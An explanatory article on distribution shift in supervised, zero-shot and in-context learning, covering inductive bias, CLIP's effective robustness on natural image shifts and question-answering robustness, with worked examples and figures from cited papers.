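# Distribution shift in zero-shot and in-context learning: what changes from supervised learning, and which inductive biases pretraining and prompting supply

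## What do distribution shift, inductive bias and prompting mean?

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine-learning model learned from and the data people later use it on. In supervised learning, developers train a model for one task on one labelled dataset, such as several thousand X-rays marked healthy or ill. If another hospital has a different scanner, the model may make more mistakes there. For many current systems, developers instead start with pretraining, in which the model learns from a very large general collection of text, or of images with captions, before anyone has chosen a particular task. A user then sets the task in a prompt, which is the text or other input the model receives when it is used. Such a model has no training set for the task, so its answers depend heavily on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another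 when both fit the examples equally well.

### Three kinds of shift

A supervised learner starts from n examples (x_1, y_1), …, (x_n, y_n), where x is an input, such as a photograph, and y is its label. A loss function gives a number for how bad a single prediction is. Training adjusts the weights (the internal numbers) of a model f to make the average loss small:

average loss = (1/n) Σ loss(f(x_i), y_i)

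This average is used in place of the expected loss over p_train(x, y), the distribution that produced the examples, because nobody can compute that expected loss. The substitution works as long as new examples come from the same distribution. Under distribution shift, they come from a different distribution, p_test(x, y), and a low average loss in training no longer guarantees a low loss in use.

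If the two distributions may differ in any way at all, no method can help. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, illustrates this with a classifier of cats and dogs. Suppose the pictures stay the same but all the labels swap, so that "cat" now means dog. A learner that sees only unlabelled test pictures cannot distinguish this world from one in which nothing happened. Useful theory therefore assumes that part of the distribution stays fixed. One can write the joint distribution as p(x) p(y | x) or as p(y) p(x | y), and *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sorts the common kinds of shift by the factor that changes:

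- Covariate shift: p_test(x) ≠ p_train(x), while p(y | x) stays the same. A classifier that learned cats and dogs from photographs receives cartoons.
- Label shift: p_test(y) ≠ p_train(y), while p(x | y) stays the same. A disease becomes more common, but its symptoms do not change.
- Concept shift: p_test(y | x) ≠ p_train(y | x), while p(x) stays the same. People in different parts of the United States have different names for the same soft drink.

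Usage varies a little. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) follows the taxonomy of Moreno-Torres and colleagues, which also counts a change in p(x | y) as concept shift when p(y) stays fixed, and puts all other shifts in a residual class.

The available remedies depend on the kind of shift. Under covariate shift, a developer can weight each training example by p_test(x) / p_train(x) to make the training set resemble the test distribution. This fails where p_train(x) is zero. For example, reweighting a training set of photographs can't add cartoons to it. When the concept itself changes abruptly, the textbook chapter gives few remedies besides collecting new labels and retraining.

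### Spurious features

A spurious feature is a cue that predicts the label in some data but has no stable connection with it. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes a thought experiment with pictures of cows and camels, in which most of the cows stand on green pasture and most of the camels in desert. A neural network trained on these pictures fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, because it has reached a low training error by labelling green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels.

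Under the three definitions, this is a covariate shift. A cow on sand is still a cow, so p(y | x) is the same for the whole picture. But the relation between the background alone and the label has changed, since green went with "cow" in the training pictures and sand on a beach is not evidence of a camel. A model that relies on the background therefore faces something like a concept shift, while one that relies on the animal's shape does not. A single dataset may not show which feature is reliable, so Arjovsky and colleagues suggest comparing data from several sources. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on pasture and 90% in another's, the link between grass and cows varies, which is a reason to distrust it.

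*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports a real case like the cow example. A commercial image tagger labelled a picture of a cow on an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top five tags for a picture of cows on a beach were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". A few pictures are only an anecdote, but the paper also reports a controlled measurement using wildlife cameras at 20 fixed sites in the American Southwest. A classifier made errors on 19.06% of new pictures from the sites in its training data and on 41.04% of pictures from other sites, although the species were the same. When the researchers cropped the pictures to the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%. The error rate still more than doubled at new sites, so the scenery around the animal is probably not the whole cause. Lighting and camera type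 also differ between sites.

### Inductive bias

The cow classifier could have fitted its training pictures using shape or background. Such a choice always remains while some inputs are unseen. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a small example where the alternatives can be counted. An unknown function f maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. The learner sees f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and must predict f(0).

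The rule f1(x) = x fits all three observations and predicts 0 at x = 0. The rule f2(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), keeping only the remainder after division by 19, also fits them because the added product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, but it predicts 9 at x = 0. Each of the 16 unseen inputs could have any of 19 values, so 19^16 functions agree with the data. Exactly 19^15 of them give each possible answer at x = 0. More observations reduce the total, but the remaining functions still divide equally among the 19 answers at any unseen input.

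Most people choose f1 because it looks simpler, which is already an inductive bias. Counting the rules in each family does not remove this bias, because there are 361 straight-line rules a1·x + a0 and also 361 rules of the form x³ − 4x² + a1·x + a0, which include f2. Past experience does not settle the choice by logic alone either. Ebtekar and colleagues treat each earlier problem as one data point and get the same even split over what the next problem might be.

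Such results, known as "no free lunch" theorems, are easy to overinterpret because the count gives equal weight to every conceivable function, and nearly all of those are tables of values without any pattern. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) denies that the theorems bear directly on how people should build models. The need for some preference among functions is not disputed. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes Mitchell's older definition of bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" beyond agreement with the training examples.

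*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) distinguishes restriction biases, which forbid some rules outright, from soft biases, which only make some rules less favoured. For data that lie on a straight line, a developer could impose a restriction bias by allowing only straight lines, or a soft bias by allowing a polynomial with high powers of x and adding a penalty Σ γ^j w_j², where w_j is the coefficient of x^j and γ is greater than 1. This penalises higher powers more heavily, so the soft bias also selects the straight line, which fits the data with the smallest penalty. If the data curve, the higher terms come into use. A pretrained model's bias seems mostly soft in this sense, since a prompt can often move the model from one rule to another.

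A version with text will serve as a running example. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, showed language models a set of labelled reviews. Every review with the label 1 was a positive review of a film, and every review with the label 0 was a negative review of a restaurant. Two rules fit perfectly:

- h1, sentiment: 1 if the review is positive, 0 if it is negative.
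- h2, topic: 1 if the review is about a film, 0 if it is about a restaurant.

The rules disagree on a glowing restaurant review, where h1 gives 1 and h2 gives 0, and on a hostile film review, where h1 gives 0 and h2 gives 1. The examples are underspecified because the user could have meant either rule. If the user wants to sort reviews by sentiment, topic is the spurious feature, and vice versa. To measure a model's bias, Si and colleagues tested it only on reviews where the rules disagree and computed the share of answers that match h1. On a balanced test set, a share of one half means no clear preference.

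### How a prompted model classifies

CLIP is an image model that OpenAI released in 2021 and trained on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet (Radford, Kim and colleagues, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, two networks that turn their inputs into vectors (lists of numbers) of the same length. Training compares these vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Each training step takes 32,768 image-text pairs, raises the similarity between each image and its own text, and lowers it for every mismatched image and text.

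Classification reuses this ability to match pictures with text:

1. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a cow." and "A photo of a camel."
2. The text encoder turns each sentence k into a vector, and the image encoder turns the picture into a vector.
3. The program computes the cosine similarity c_k between the picture and each sentence.
4. It multiplies the similarities by a scale factor s, which CLIP learned during pretraining, and converts them to probabilities with the softmax function: P(k | image) = exp(s·c_k) / Σ_j exp(s·c_j).
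5. The class with the highest probability is the answer.

A small difference in similarity can produce a large difference in probability. If the cow sentence scores 0.28 and the camel sentence 0.24, and s is 100 (the largest value the training allowed), the scaled scores differ by 4 and the cow sentence receives about 98% of the probability.

The sentences matter because a class name alone can be ambiguous. "Boxer" is a breed of dog in one of the test datasets, but without context, the text encoder could represent the word as an athlete. Captions in the pretraining data are also seldom single words. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet, a standard dataset of labelled photographs, just by placing each name in the sentence "A photo of a {label}."

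A language model classifies without a separate vector for each class. It has learned to predict how a text continues, and so it assigns a probability to any continuation. In the basic format of Si and colleagues, the prompt contains sixteen reviews. The word "Input:" comes before each one, and "Label:" and then 1 or 0 come after it. The new review follows in the same format, with nothing after "Label:". The program reads off the probability of each label word at that point and takes the larger:

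answer = the class y with the highest p(v(y) | prompt)

Here v(y) is the label word that stands for class y. If "1" has probability 0.6 and "0" has 0.3, the answer is class 1, and the remaining 0.1, spread over other words, does not affect the answer. The user may choose other label words, such as "positive" and "negative", which suggest the sentiment rule, whereas "1" and "0" suggest neither rule. Models also tend to favour a label that is frequent in the prompt or appears near its end, so Si and colleagues shuffled the examples and calibrated the label probabilities before comparing them.

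### Four ways to use a pretrained model

Neither procedure changes the pretrained weights, but changing the prompt produces a different classifier. Other methods train something on the task. The four relevant here differ in the data they use and in what they change.

| Method | Data about the task | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot use | Class names or an instruction, no examples | None |
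| In-context learning | A few demonstrations (worked examples) in the prompt | None |
| Linear probe | A labelled training set | Only those of a new linear classifier on the model's fixed outputs |
| Fine-tuning | A labelled training set, often thousands of examples or more | Some or all of the pretrained weights |

The term "in-context learning" comes from *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's language model GPT-3. Brown and colleagues typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 demonstrations, as many as fit in its short input window. They left open whether a model learns a new task from the demonstrations or recognises one from pretraining. "Zero-shot" is similarly ambiguous. In computer vision it used to mean recognising categories absent from training, but Radford and colleagues use it for datasets the model wasn't trained on.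 Their model, CLIP, may therefore have seen many captioned images of a category, such as cows, before being tested on it zero-shot.

Zero-shot CLIP and a linear probe on CLIP are more alike than they appear in the table. Both apply a linear classifier to the image vector. In zero-shot CLIP (step 3 above), the text encoder supplies the classifier's weights, while a probe learns them from labelled pictures. In a comparison over 20 datasets, zero-shot CLIP matched the average accuracy of probes trained on four labelled pictures per class. Radford and colleagues think this is probably because a sentence names the concept directly, whereas a single picture contains many things and fits many hypotheses about what the concept is. Probes trained on the full training sets were 10 to 25 percentage points more accurate than zero-shot CLIP on most datasets.

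A model without task-specific training data cannot learn the accidental patterns in a task's dataset, which is why the lecture slides *Empirical Phenomena in Robust Generalization* describe zero-shot models as "inherently robust". Brown and colleagues made the weaker claim that zero-shot use avoids spurious correlations unless they are widespread in the pretraining data. For example, most pictures of cows on the internet may well have pasture in the background. Whether prompted models do better under shift than their ordinary accuracy would predict (their effective robustness) has to be measured. Demonstrations can also reintroduce the problem on a small scale, as in the sixteen reviews, where topic perfectly predicts the label.

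## What shifts when the model was never trained on the task?

In supervised learning, distribution shift is a single mismatch between p_train and p_test. A prompted model's answers depend on the pretraining data, the wording of the prompt, the demonstrations and the query, and any of these may not match the others.

### One gap in supervised learning

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on the error of a two-class classifier after a shift. One of their examples is a spam filter. Developers train it on the email of current users (the source domain, S) and then apply it to the email of a new user (the target domain, T). For every classifier h in the family H from which the developers choose,

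ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

- ε_T(h) is the target error, the share of the new user's messages that h gets wrong.
- ε_S(h) is the source error, the same share for the current users. Training makes this term small.
- d(S, T) is a distance between the domains. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some share of the source inputs and on some share of the target inputs. The distance is twice the largest difference between these two shares, over all pairs of classifiers in H.
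- λ is the best joint error, the smallest value of ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) that any single classifier h* in H can reach.

The proof starts from the fact that, on the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. Their rate of disagreement on the target exceeds the rate on the source by at most ½ d(S, T). On the source, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so that rate is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Combining these inequalities gives the bound, since λ is the sum of h*'s errors on the source and the target. Estimating the distance from finite samples adds a term to the bound that shrinks as the samples grow.

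The film and restaurant reviews from Si and colleagues illustrate the terms. Suppose the source contains only positive film reviews and negative restaurant reviews, the target contains all four combinations in equal numbers, and the user wants to classify sentiment. Let H contain only the sentiment rule and the topic rule. Both have a source error of 0, and λ is 0 because the sentiment rule is also right on every target review. The rules never disagree on the source but disagree on half of the target, so d = 2 × 0.5 = 1. The bound is 0 + 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 for both rules, although the topic rule gets half of the target reviews wrong and the sentiment rule gets none wrong. Which rule the learner uses depends on its inductive bias.

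A large λ means the two domains need different rules. If the source labels followed sentiment and the target labels followed topic, over the same balanced mix of reviews, they would conflict on half the reviews. Any rule would misclassify each of those reviews in one domain or the other, so λ would be 0.5. In such cases, Ben-David and colleagues do not expect training on the source alone to produce a good target classifier.

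Developers can estimate the distance between source and target inputs without task labels by training a separate classifier to tell them apart. The more easily it does so, the greater the distance. But this requires samples from both domains, and developers often can't get source samples when the source is a commercial model's pretraining data.

### Five gaps for a prompted model

The bound does not carry over directly to prompting. Pretraining documents are not labelled reviews, so there is no source error on the task, and the prompt adds new data. At least four distributions matter: p_pre over pretraining documents (or captioned images), p_prompt over complete prompts in the user's chosen format, p_demo over demonstrations, and p_query over the inputs the user wants answered.

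*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) classifies studies partly by the "locus" of a shift, meaning which datasets it lies between, and lists pretraining–test shifts separately from training–test shifts. Prompts need a finer division, so the table below combines shifts described in *Understanding In-Context Learning with a Pelican Soup Framework* (Chiang and Yogatama, 2024) and *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024). In the table, x_q is the query, z is the complete prompt, and h is the rule the user wants. The task prior π(h) is the weight the pretrained model gives to h before it sees any demonstrations. As before, v(y) is the label word for class y, and m(w) is the usual meaning of a word w in the pretraining data.

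| Gap | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Input gap | p_pre(x_q) is very small | CLIP, which learned from web pictures, receives a scan of a handwritten digit |
| Format gap | p_pre(z) is far below that of ordinary text of the same length | Sixteen unrelated reviews follow one another, each with a 1 or 0 after it |
| Mapping gap | π(h) is very small, or h contradicts the usual rule | The user wants an invented arithmetic in which 2 + 2 is 5 |
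| Demonstration gap | p_demo(x) ≠ p_query(x) | The demonstrations praise films and criticise restaurants, and the query praises a restaurant |
| Label-word gap | m(v(y)) ≠ y | The word "positive" stands for hostile reviews |

A prompt can differ greatly in format from pretraining text even when every part of it is familiar. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with biographies, which typically move from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation. A prompt made of the sentences "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" instead jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", a rare sequence in ordinary text. When the prompt ended with "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 still gave "Polish" the highest probability. Xie and colleagues explain this by proposing that the model infers what the examples have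 in common. Label words also recur far more often in a prompt than in most documents.

This gap is probably smaller in current chat models than it was in GPT-3. Developers usually follow pretraining with instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions paired with suitable responses. These pairs often have a fixed format in which an answer follows each input, and Chiang and Yogatama argue that this makes in-context learning easier.

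The mapping gap resembles concept shift, but there is no single earlier p(y | x) to compare with the task's. In pretraining documents, a review may come before a star rating, a translation, or a reply from the restaurant. Pretraining therefore exposes the model to many rules for continuing the same text, and the gap depends on how much weight the model gives the requested rule relative to the others.

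Chiang and Yogatama estimate how much the label-word gap adds to the loss, assuming a language model that has learned the probabilities of its training text perfectly. If a is the prior probability of the link between the label words and their meanings in the prompt, the link adds −(1/T) ln a to their upper bound on the average loss over T demonstrations. With 16 demonstrations, a link with a prior probability of one in ten adds 0.14, and a link with a probability of one in a million adds 0.86. If nothing else added to the loss, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct label words would be at least 87% with the common link and at least 42% with the rare one. More demonstrations reduce the amount added in both cases. The assumption of a perfect model is strong here because prompts are rare in the training text, and a real model's probabilities may be least reliable for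 such unusual sequences.

Much of the theory covers only some of these gaps. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) defines three shifts for a small model that learns linear regression from prompts:

- Task shift: the rules behind the prompts change between pretraining and testing. This corresponds to the mapping gap.
- Covariate shift: the inputs in the prompts come from a different distribution than in pretraining, which is an input gap for the demonstrations and the query together.
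- Query shift: the query comes from a different distribution than the demonstrations in the same prompt. This is the demonstration gap.

This setting cannot have a format gap, because the pretraining data already consist of prompts in the test format, or a label-word gap, because the labels are numbers. Mao and colleagues therefore say it is unclear how such results correspond to real language models with massive pretraining data.

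If the entire prompt is treated as one input, there is again only a single gap. *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts* (2023) uses the term "covariate shift over prompts" when the prompts change but the relation between a prompt and its correct answer does not. Replacing mostly positive numbers with negative ones is an example, but adding noise to the labels is not, because it changes the best prediction for the same prompt. This definition is precise, but it does not identify which part of a prompt caused a failure.

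### The review task in three settings

Suppose a developer trains a classifier from scratch on positive film reviews and negative restaurant reviews, and uses it on both positive and negative reviews of films and restaurants. The only gap between training and use is the covariate shift between p_train and p_test. The format stays the same, and the classifier's two outputs are just numbered, so the developer could rename the classes without changing any prediction.

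In zero-shot use, a user instead asks a pretrained language model whether a review is positive or negative. The prompt contains no demonstrations, which removes the demonstration gap and the accidental link between topic and label. The input gap is probably small for restaurant reviews in English and larger for a language with little text online. The mapping gap is small for sentiment but could be large for a company sorting reviews by its own internal complaint codes. The label words now have to define the task. "Positive" and "negative" can do this, but a bare request to answer "1" or "0" gives the model no rule for choosing between them.

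In-context learning with the sixteen reviews can involve all five gaps. The demonstrations cover only two of the four combinations of topic and sentiment, so a query from the other two creates a demonstration gap. The string of unrelated reviews adds a format gap. With "1" and "0" as label words, whether the model classifies by sentiment or topic depends on preferences it learned in pretraining.

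If the user labels the hostile reviews "positive", the prompt fits two descriptions equally well. The user may want an ordinary rule with misleading label words, or a rule that contradicts pretraining with ordinary label words. The prompt is the same either way, so sometimes only the user's intention distinguishes the mapping gap from the label-word gap.

### Can a model use cues from a benchmark it never trained on?

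According to the lecture slides *Zero-Shot Generalization*, a zero-shot model's accuracy on each dataset should mostly reflect how hard that dataset is, because the model was not trained on the dataset's spurious correlations. For the same reason, the slides argue, a language model instruction-tuned on some tasks and tested on others should avoid the biases of the test tasks.

The argument is plausible because a learner can pick up such a cue only by seeing it together with the label. A classifier trained on one wildlife camera's pictures may associate the scenery in them with coyotes, but a zero-shot model that never saw those pictures has no such association.

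But this reasoning covers only cues that are peculiar to the benchmark. Radford and colleagues, like Brown and colleagues, caution that a model can still use cues shared by the pretraining data and the test data. If p_pre(cow | pasture) is high and the test pictures have the same pattern, the background helps CLIP recognize cows in the test but can cause errors when a cow is on a beach. This weakness doesn't show up in the test score, because the cue works in the test pictures. Pretraining may also supply false cues that a benchmark lacks. For example, web captions might mention pastures mainly when there are cows in them, while a carefully balanced dataset might contain many empty pastures.

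Information about a benchmark can also reach a model through its developers. Radford and colleagues acknowledge that they repeatedly checked CLIP's performance on full validation sets, often with thousands of examples, to guide its development. They did not train the weights on these labels, but the results could influence which design choices they kept. They also describe their main collection of 27 datasets as co-adapted with CLIP's development and capabilities. The claim that a language model never trained on a task needs separate checking, since its instruction tuning may have included examples of that task.

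A zero-shot model may do equally well on several benchmarks because they all resemble its pretraining data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that such a model can look robust and still fail when the goal, the interaction protocol or a hidden assumption changes. For example, a language model that classifies film and restaurant reviews equally well might fail when the user asks it to judge only the service.

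### Why "out-of-distribution" is hard to define

Data are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from outside the distribution a model learned from. In supervised learning, a developer can compare the training set with the test data. For language models, *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary between in-distribution and OOD data as blurry, because the training text is so broad and varied.

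Even very large pretraining datasets lack some kinds of input. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP correctly classified only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard dataset on which even a simple classifier trained on the raw pixels did better. When they searched CLIP's pretraining images, they found almost none similar to MNIST's. They could trace the failure to this gap because they had the pretraining data, which outside researchers usually lack for commercial models.

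In *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) call a training distribution fully observable if a representative sample is available, partially observable if only summary statistics or an unrepresentative subset are available, and unobservable if there is no sample. They note that pretraining data often fall into the last two categories. This makes it hard to compute the distance in Ben-David and colleagues' bound, or to run any other test that compares new inputs with training examples.

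A modern model also has more than one training distribution, so Wang and colleagues define OOD separately for each training stage k, such as pretraining or instruction tuning. An input x is OOD for stage k if it is unlikely under that stage's data, for example if p_k(x) is below a threshold τ_k. A coding request in an unusual format may be in-distribution for pretraining, which included plenty of code, but OOD for instruction tuning. If the model then fails, it may handle the programming language well but misinterpret the request, which more training on programming would not fix.

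The threshold in the formula is hard to set because almost every long text is unique, so its exact probability is tiny even when its subject and style are ordinary. Researchers have to decide which properties count before they can call a text unusual. For example, a medical question may have a common format but involve a new drug and a patient group that rarely appears in the data. Labeling the whole question "in" or "out" of distribution hides these differences.

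One solution is to control the training data. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports an experiment with a language model trained from scratch, letter by letter, on TinyStories, a collection of stories generated by GPT-4. These stories should contain essentially no typos, so the researchers could create an out-of-distribution test by adding one typo to each of a chosen share of the words. Similarly, *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) uses artificial tasks whose pretraining distribution the researchers chose. These methods give "out-of-distribution" an exact meaning, but only for small models trained on much simpler data than commercial systems are.

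Other researchers estimate how much their test data overlaps with existing training data. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, uses such an estimate to support its out-of-distribution (OOD) label. It estimates, at 95% confidence, that for at least 90% of open-source models, the training data overlaps by no more than 5% with a set of the benchmark's images. The estimate doesn't cover closed models, which need separate evidence.

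Distribution shift can also be defined without reference to pretraining, as a difference between sets of prompts. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) finds significant differences in real prompts over time, between groups of users and between regions. In one pair, a typical prompt from month 4 asked for sentences with the word "impartial", while an atypical one from month 9 asked the model to write prompts for the image generator Midjourney. Such a comparison shows that usage has changed, but either kind of prompt may be common or rare in the pretraining data. In a long conversation, the inputs also depend on the model's earlier answers, so they do not come from a fixed distribution.

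Robustness studies often avoid the question of what shifts by choosing a reference distribution, a dataset that they treat as in-distribution. For image models, this is usually ImageNet. A supervised ImageNet classifier trained on data from that distribution, but zero-shot CLIP did not train on ImageNet's labelled training set. When CLIP's accuracy drops from ImageNet photographs to sketches, the drop is therefore a difference between two test sets, either of which its pretraining data may cover well or badly.

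## Are zero-shot and in-context models more robust than supervised ones?

Zero-shot and in-context models are more robust than supervised ones in most published comparisons. On natural shifts in photographs and in question answering, they usually lose less accuracy than supervised models with the same score on the reference distribution. They are not always more accurate, though, and the size of their advantage depends on the dataset researchers choose as the reference.

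### Effective robustness

Accuracy under shift is a poor measure of robustness, because a better classifier tends to do better on every test set. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) give an example with two models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Model A classifies 80% of the reference images and 75% of the shifted ones correctly. Model B classifies 90% and 76% correctly. B is slightly more accurate under shift, but its accuracy drops by 14 percentage points while A's drops by only 5, so Taori and colleagues call A more robust.

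To make such comparisons exact, they ask how well an ordinary model with the same reference accuracy would do under the shift. "Ordinary" here means trained on ImageNet's standard training set without any special technique for robustness. Each ordinary model gives one point on a plot, with its reference accuracy on the horizontal axis and its accuracy under shift on the vertical axis. The points lie close to a straight line if both accuracies go through the logit transformation first:

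logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x))

The ratio x / (1 − x) is the odds of a correct answer, so an accuracy of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The transformation stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where a gain of one point is a large relative change. Linear regression then finds the slope w and the intercept b of the line, which gives a predicted accuracy under shift, β(x), for each reference accuracy x:

logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b

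Effective robustness, ρ, is the difference between the actual accuracy and the predicted one:

ρ = accuracy under shift − β(reference accuracy)

Suppose w is 1 and b is −ln 2, so the shift halves the odds. Model A's odds fall from 4 to 2, so the line predicts 66.7% accuracy, and A's effective robustness is 75 − 66.7 = 8.3 points. Model B's odds fall from 9 to 4.5, so the line predicts 81.8%, and B's effective robustness is 76 − 81.8 = −5.8 points. A model exactly on the line has zero effective robustness even though it loses accuracy under the shift.

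This definition is useful only if ordinary models fall near a line. Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, 78 of them ordinary in this sense. On ImageNetV2, a new test set built by repeating ImageNet's collection procedure, the line fitted the ordinary models almost perfectly (r² = 1.00, where 1 is a perfect fit). On ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against varied backgrounds, r² was 0.95. Models with very different network designs fell near the same line, and most techniques meant to improve robustness did not raise models above it. Training on much more data sometimes did. One model trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, but another trained on 300 million images had −0.23.

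The correlation between the two accuracies has exceptions. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) notes that Miller and colleagues confirmed it for a wider range of shifts in 2021, but that it fails for some corrupted images and for some shifts that occur in real use. Occasionally the two accuracies move in opposite directions. *CNS-Bench* (2025) again found a correlation on a benchmark that varies the strength of each disturbance continuously.

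A high effective robustness can also come from a low reference score. Taori and colleagues therefore define a second quantity, relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy under shift when a developer modifies a model. In their tests on video frames, models trained on deliberately misleading images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one dataset. But for ResNet-50, a common design, this training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by an average of 8.5 points, even though it made the models more consistent.

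### CLIP on natural shifts

Since zero-shot models do not train on the benchmark, Radford and colleagues expected them to have much higher effective robustness. They tested CLIP on seven natural shifts, meaning datasets of unmodified images from other sources. These were ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet Sketch, ImageNet-R (paintings, sculptures and other renditions), ImageNet-A (photographs that an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 had misclassified) and two sets of video frames. ResNet-101, an ordinary ImageNet classifier, made five times as many mistakes on these datasets as on ImageNet. Every zero-shot CLIP model was well above the line for ImageNet models, and these models shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%.

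In a later test of a smaller CLIP model, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, report a zero-shot accuracy of 67.93% on ImageNet and an average of 57.37% on five of the same natural shifts. They calculate an effective robustness of 30.28 points, so their line predicts an accuracy of only 27.09% under shift. CLIP lost fewer than 11 points under shift, compared with about 41 for a model on the line.

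This result alone does not show that avoiding ImageNet's training set makes a model robust, because CLIP also differs from ordinary classifiers in its much larger pretraining dataset and in learning from captions. To separate these factors, Radford and colleagues kept the best CLIP model's image encoder unchanged and trained a linear probe on it with the full ImageNet training set. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 76.2% to 85.4%, but average accuracy under shift fell slightly. Accuracy fell most on ImageNet-R (4.7 points) and ObjectNet (3.8), and less on ImageNet Sketch (2.8) and ImageNet-A (1.9). It did not change significantly on the video frames, and clearly rose only on ImageNetV2, the dataset most like ImageNet.

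The probe on CLIP's features had about the same effective robustness as the best earlier ImageNet models. Most of the drop from zero-shot CLIP is due to the probe's higher ImageNet score, which raises the accuracy expected under shift, while the actual accuracy under shift hardly changed. The probe is therefore the better choice for ordinary photographs, and zero-shot CLIP is better for sketches or paintings.

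Radford and colleagues also trained probes on between 1 and 128 labelled pictures per class. These probes had higher effective robustness than ordinary ImageNet models, but their advantage shrank as the number of pictures grew and had mostly disappeared with the full training set. With 16 pictures per class, a probe matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less accurate under shift. This comparison is easier to interpret than the others because the two models have equal ImageNet accuracy, so it does not depend on the slope of a fitted line.

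Some of the benefit of zero-shot use comes from being able to choose the class names, rather than from recognising unusual images better. The video datasets have broad classes such as "person", which ImageNet lacks. An ImageNet classifier's prediction counts as "person" if it is "baseball player", "bridegroom" or "scuba diver", but the classifier has no suitable class for most other people. With CLIP, the user can write "person" as the class name. Using each dataset's own class names raised CLIP's average effective robustness by 5 points, mostly because of large gains on a few datasets.

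Fine-tuning the whole model can cost more accuracy than training a probe. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports the accuracy of a mid-sized CLIP model before and after standard fine-tuning on ImageNet:

| Test set | Zero-shot (%) | Fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.35 | 81.30 |
| ImageNetV2 | 61.90 | 70.60 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 48.30 | 45.10 |
| ImageNet-R | 77.60 | 65.60 |
| ImageNet-A | 50.10 | 36.60 |

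Again, accuracy rises on the dataset most like ImageNet and falls on the others. Unlike a probe, fine-tuning changes the image vectors, which may be why accuracy drops so much on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A here.

CLIP's advantage does not extend to every kind of shift. *The Geometry of Robustness* also tested the model on adversarial examples, which are images with tiny changes computed to cause a mistake. Under these attacks, its ImageNet accuracy fell to 0% both before and after fine-tuning. Taori and colleagues had already found that robustness to artificial changes poorly predicts robustness on natural images. Across their models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions such as blur and noise, and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks.

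### Language models on question answering

Radford and colleagues left open whether language models such as GPT would show the same pattern. Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues tested this with more than 350 models in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (2022). Their reference distribution was SQuAD, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. The 15 other datasets included questions about Amazon reviews, Reddit posts, news stories, film plots and medical articles. They scored models by F1, which measures how much the words in a model's answer overlap with those in the correct answer. People score about 95 on SQuAD.

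The models had between 11 million and 175 billion parameters and included BERT, T5, GPT-2 and OPT, all now old. Zero-shot models received only the passage and the question. For in-context learning, the prompt also contained examples from SQuAD, even when the question came from another dataset. The remaining models were trained on SQuAD in various ways, and Awadalla and colleagues fitted their baseline to the fully fine-tuned ones.

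The zero-shot and in-context models were well above this baseline. But the fully fine-tuned models scored highest on SQuAD, and the best of them did about as well on the other datasets as the best in-context model, which it beat by more than 10 points on SQuAD. So in 2022, prompted models had more consistent scores across datasets than fine-tuned ones, but did not give better answers on unfamiliar datasets.

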